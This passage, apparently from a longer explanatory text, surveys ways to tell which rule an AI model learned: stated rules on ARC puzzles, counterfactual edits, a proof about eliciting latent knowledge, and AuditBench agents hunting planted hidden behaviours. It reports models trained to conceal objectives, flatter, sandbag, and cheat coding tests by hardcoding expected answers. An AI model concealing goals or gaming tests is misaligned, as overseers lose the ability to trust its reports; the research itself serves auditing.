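Grid puzzles also test learning from examples in a prompt, but the solver has to work out a new rule for each puzzle. A puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, then a new grid to change in the same way. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Researchers normally score only the answer grid, so a solver that has found a different rule from the intended one still gets full marks whenever that rule gives the right grid.

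### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to state their rule in words along with each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 160 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and rules that did not fit them. Four people independently sorted the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 85% of them on average.

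In one puzzle, the solver has to give the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the digit that appeared least often or, if several tied, the second smallest of those tied. The table applies both rules to four invented rows.

| Row | Intended rule: middle colour | Claude's rule: rarest digit, or second smallest in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 5 2 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 6 8 | 6 | 6 |
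| 6 3 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 7 7 7 4 | 7 | 4 |

The rules agree on the first two rows and disagree on the last two, which are diagnostic cases. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted every example and gave the right answer for the test grid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a very similar rule. The size of a digit should not matter, because the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, and someone looking at the coloured squares could not use size.

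The next table shows how often each solver's grid was right, and what share of those right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The models could run Python code.

| Solver | Right answers, text | Of these, unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, images | Of these, unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 21% |
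| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 39% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | 7% |

When given the grids as text, o3 got slightly more right than people did with images, but its right answers were three to four times as likely to come with an unintended or wrong rule. The comparison is imperfect because people never saw the digits, so they could not have been misled by them, and because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers. Leaving those out raises the share of people's right answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule from 7% to 9%. The image figures for Gemini and Claude are based on only about 30 right answers each.

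When given the grids as images, the models often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids but got only 29% right, often because it misread details such as grid size. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a model found the intended rule, especially since a model can also score well using a different rule.

The rule o3 states also helps predict whether its answer will be right. Based on the published shares, when given puzzles as text, o3 got about 96% of grids right when it stated the intended rule, but about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Some of this gap may arise because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong answers.

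### Puzzles that separate the rules better

Models have since become much better at these puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, reported scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in a table that OpenAI published in September 2026. A model that scores this high can't be relying on rules that often fail on the test grids, but it could still be using an unintended rule that passes them. In one ConceptARC puzzle, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. It picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, and this rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids.

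Changing the digits can reveal rules that depend on them. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or #, which leaves every intended rule unchanged, and tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC, and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that GPT-5.2 had come to depend on the digits, but it doesn't show how. The model may have used them in its rules, or the familiar format may have been easier for it to process.

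More test grids per puzzle also help. If a rival rule gives the right answer on half of all possible test grids, it has a 1 in 8 chance of passing three, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles about the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open models they tested got 63% of the grids right on average, but even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

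If a model got either all or none of each puzzle's ten grids right, that 63% average would mean it got all ten right on 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on about 1%. The real result lies between these extremes, so the models were often right on some of a puzzle's grids and wrong on others. Rival rules would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying the intended rule. A model that always found the intended rule but had an independent 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right on 35% of the puzzles.

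Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity across puzzles. The puzzles clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and less by the intended concept, so the models may group puzzles differently from the puzzles' designers. The clustering does not show which rule a model used on a particular puzzle, because an intended rule and its rival can both lead to recolouring the same object.

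### Why a stated rule may not be the rule used

A language model produces a stated rule as it produces any other text, so the rule may be a plausible description that played no part in finding the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and found a match in more than 90% of cases. That rules out many invented explanations, but a model could still pass the check by using one rule and stating another if both give the same test answer, as in the middle-colour puzzle.

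The stated rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

A stronger check is to change whatever matters according to the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which does not affect the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so Gemma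 had relied on the names.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt absent from training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

Most earlier work of this kind used planted hints, where researchers add a suggested answer to a question, then remove it to see whether the model's answer changes. Good results with hints may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

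### A limit on training for honesty

A developer could try to make a model honest by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proved a limit on this approach. In one of its examples, a model learns to check code from an engineer's labels of "correct" or "faulty", and every label used in training is right. Two rules fit all the labels, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude". They give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, where an honest model would be most useful.

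The argument resembles the one about the bowls of oats. If both rules earn the highest possible reward throughout training, and the training method doesn't favour any of the models that do so, it may produce a model that copies the engineer. This can happen even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, as long as the engineer would make some in other cases.

A second theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, copying the evaluator earns more reward than honesty, so any model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must copy the evaluator.

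The first result shows that a dishonest model is possible, not that it is likely. It assumes that training favours neither kind of model, whereas real training has an inductive bias that could favour either. It also applies only to training that depends on a model's behaviour, so it does not cover methods that use the model's internal activity. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a model's concepts differ from ours, it is difficult even to define an honest answer.

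Training a model to state its rules has the same ambiguity. If people reward the statements they find convincing, their feedback fits both "state the rule you used" and "state a rule that people will accept" wherever they cannot tell the two apart.

### Hunting for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors find a hidden rule by planting one and keeping it secret. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, sending prompts and reading replies was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

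Four teams are too few for a careful comparison of methods, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One copy flattered users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

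The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
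| Model continues replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations with an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted in an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent often ignored them or used them badly. The honesty direction did harm because it often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent then followed those leads.

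One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation alone. When it had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested a possible rule, which the agent tested by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

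Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

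Having the models continue pieces of text worked best on those that had learned from documents, with success rates of up to 87%. The tool may work partly by recovering the kind of text that the researchers used to plant the behaviour. A habit that arises from a faulty reward, like the goblin metaphors, might leave no such text to recover.

### Removing what the intended rule needs

A system that still does well without information that the intended rule requires must have another way of getting the answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, applied this idea to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Its developers had reported in *Nature* that it could predict people's choices across 160 tasks. Liu and Ding changed the prompts for four tasks in three ways, described in The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that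 AI can think like a human*. The table compares Centaur's predictions with those of specialised psychological models.

| Change to the prompt | What Centaur still received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instructions | A description of the procedure and people's responses | 4 of 4 |
| Remove the instructions and the procedure | Only markers for the choices | 2 of 4 |
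| Replace the instructions with an order always to answer "J" | The false order, the procedure and people's responses | 4 of 4 |

The second row is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. People tend to alternate or repeat their choices, and a model can learn such habits without information about the task.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. A model might work out the task from the procedure and people's earlier responses, so it could do well without instructions and still use them when it has them. Centaur did predict best with the original prompts. Liu and Ding treat its failure to obey the false order as a sign that it does not understand instructions. But Centaur was fine-tuned to predict people's choices, and the people in the experiments never received that order.

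A removal test shows that a system can do without some information, but not that it ignores the information when it is present. Comparing results with and without the information gives a better idea of how much the system uses it.

### Internal features and training data

Researchers worked out the rule of the modular-addition network from its weights, and similar methods might reveal a hidden rule in a language model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

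The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The agent could only read the activations, whereas Nanda and colleagues also edited their network to confirm that it depended on the waves they had found.

The same kinds of tool have worked better on planted behaviours. One AuditBench model gave sceptical responses about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from activations, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of them.

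An auditing agent can miss a behaviour even when it has a relevant clue. Another AuditBench model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its programs. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a way to score tools by how relevant their output is to the planted behaviour. This score can overstate a tool's value, because an auditor who does not know the behaviour has to pick out the relevant part of the output unaided.

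Researchers can look for where a rule came from by tracing a behaviour to its training data. OpenAI did this when it linked the goblin metaphors to the Nerdy reward and then found the words in its fine-tuning data. Searching the data can show that the examples fit a rival rule. Training a new model without the suspected examples can show whether they caused the behaviour, though this is expensive for a large model.

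We cannot tell from the training data which rule a particular model learned. The 100 BERT runs trained on the same sentence pairs but relied on word overlap to very different degrees. A search of the data can also miss the cause, as it would have with the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

### What each method can rule out

| Method | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
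|---|---|---|
| Test inputs on which candidate rules disagree | Candidates that predict different answers from the ones the system gives | Rules that nobody has thought of |
| Remove information that the intended rule needs | The claim that good results require this information | Whether the system uses the information when it is present |
| Ask for the rule | Stated rules that conflict with the answers | Whether the stated rule produced the answers |
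| Trace the training data | A suspected cause, if the behaviour remains after retraining without it | Which of the rules that fit the data the system learned |
| Read and edit internal features | A suspected mechanism, if disabling it changes nothing | Other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour |

The most direct method is to test the system on inputs for which the possible rules give different answers, as HANS does. The other methods are often most useful for suggesting rules to test. As with a held-out test, good results on thousands of prompts from one source don't show how the system would respond to a trigger phrase that never appears in that source.

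Outside auditors may also have limited access to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how access trades off against the number of queries and the size of the network that analyses the results. In its lie-detection test, an auditor with the least access sees only the text of the model's reply. Greater access adds the word probabilities, and then the model's internal layers. The auditor makes between 100 and 3,000 queries to each model.

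*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a way to avoid a long search for the right prompt. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers while limiting how many of its parameters can change. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it and the examples do not closely resemble it. The researchers have shown this only in controlled settings and have not yet compared the method with other ways of auditing a model.
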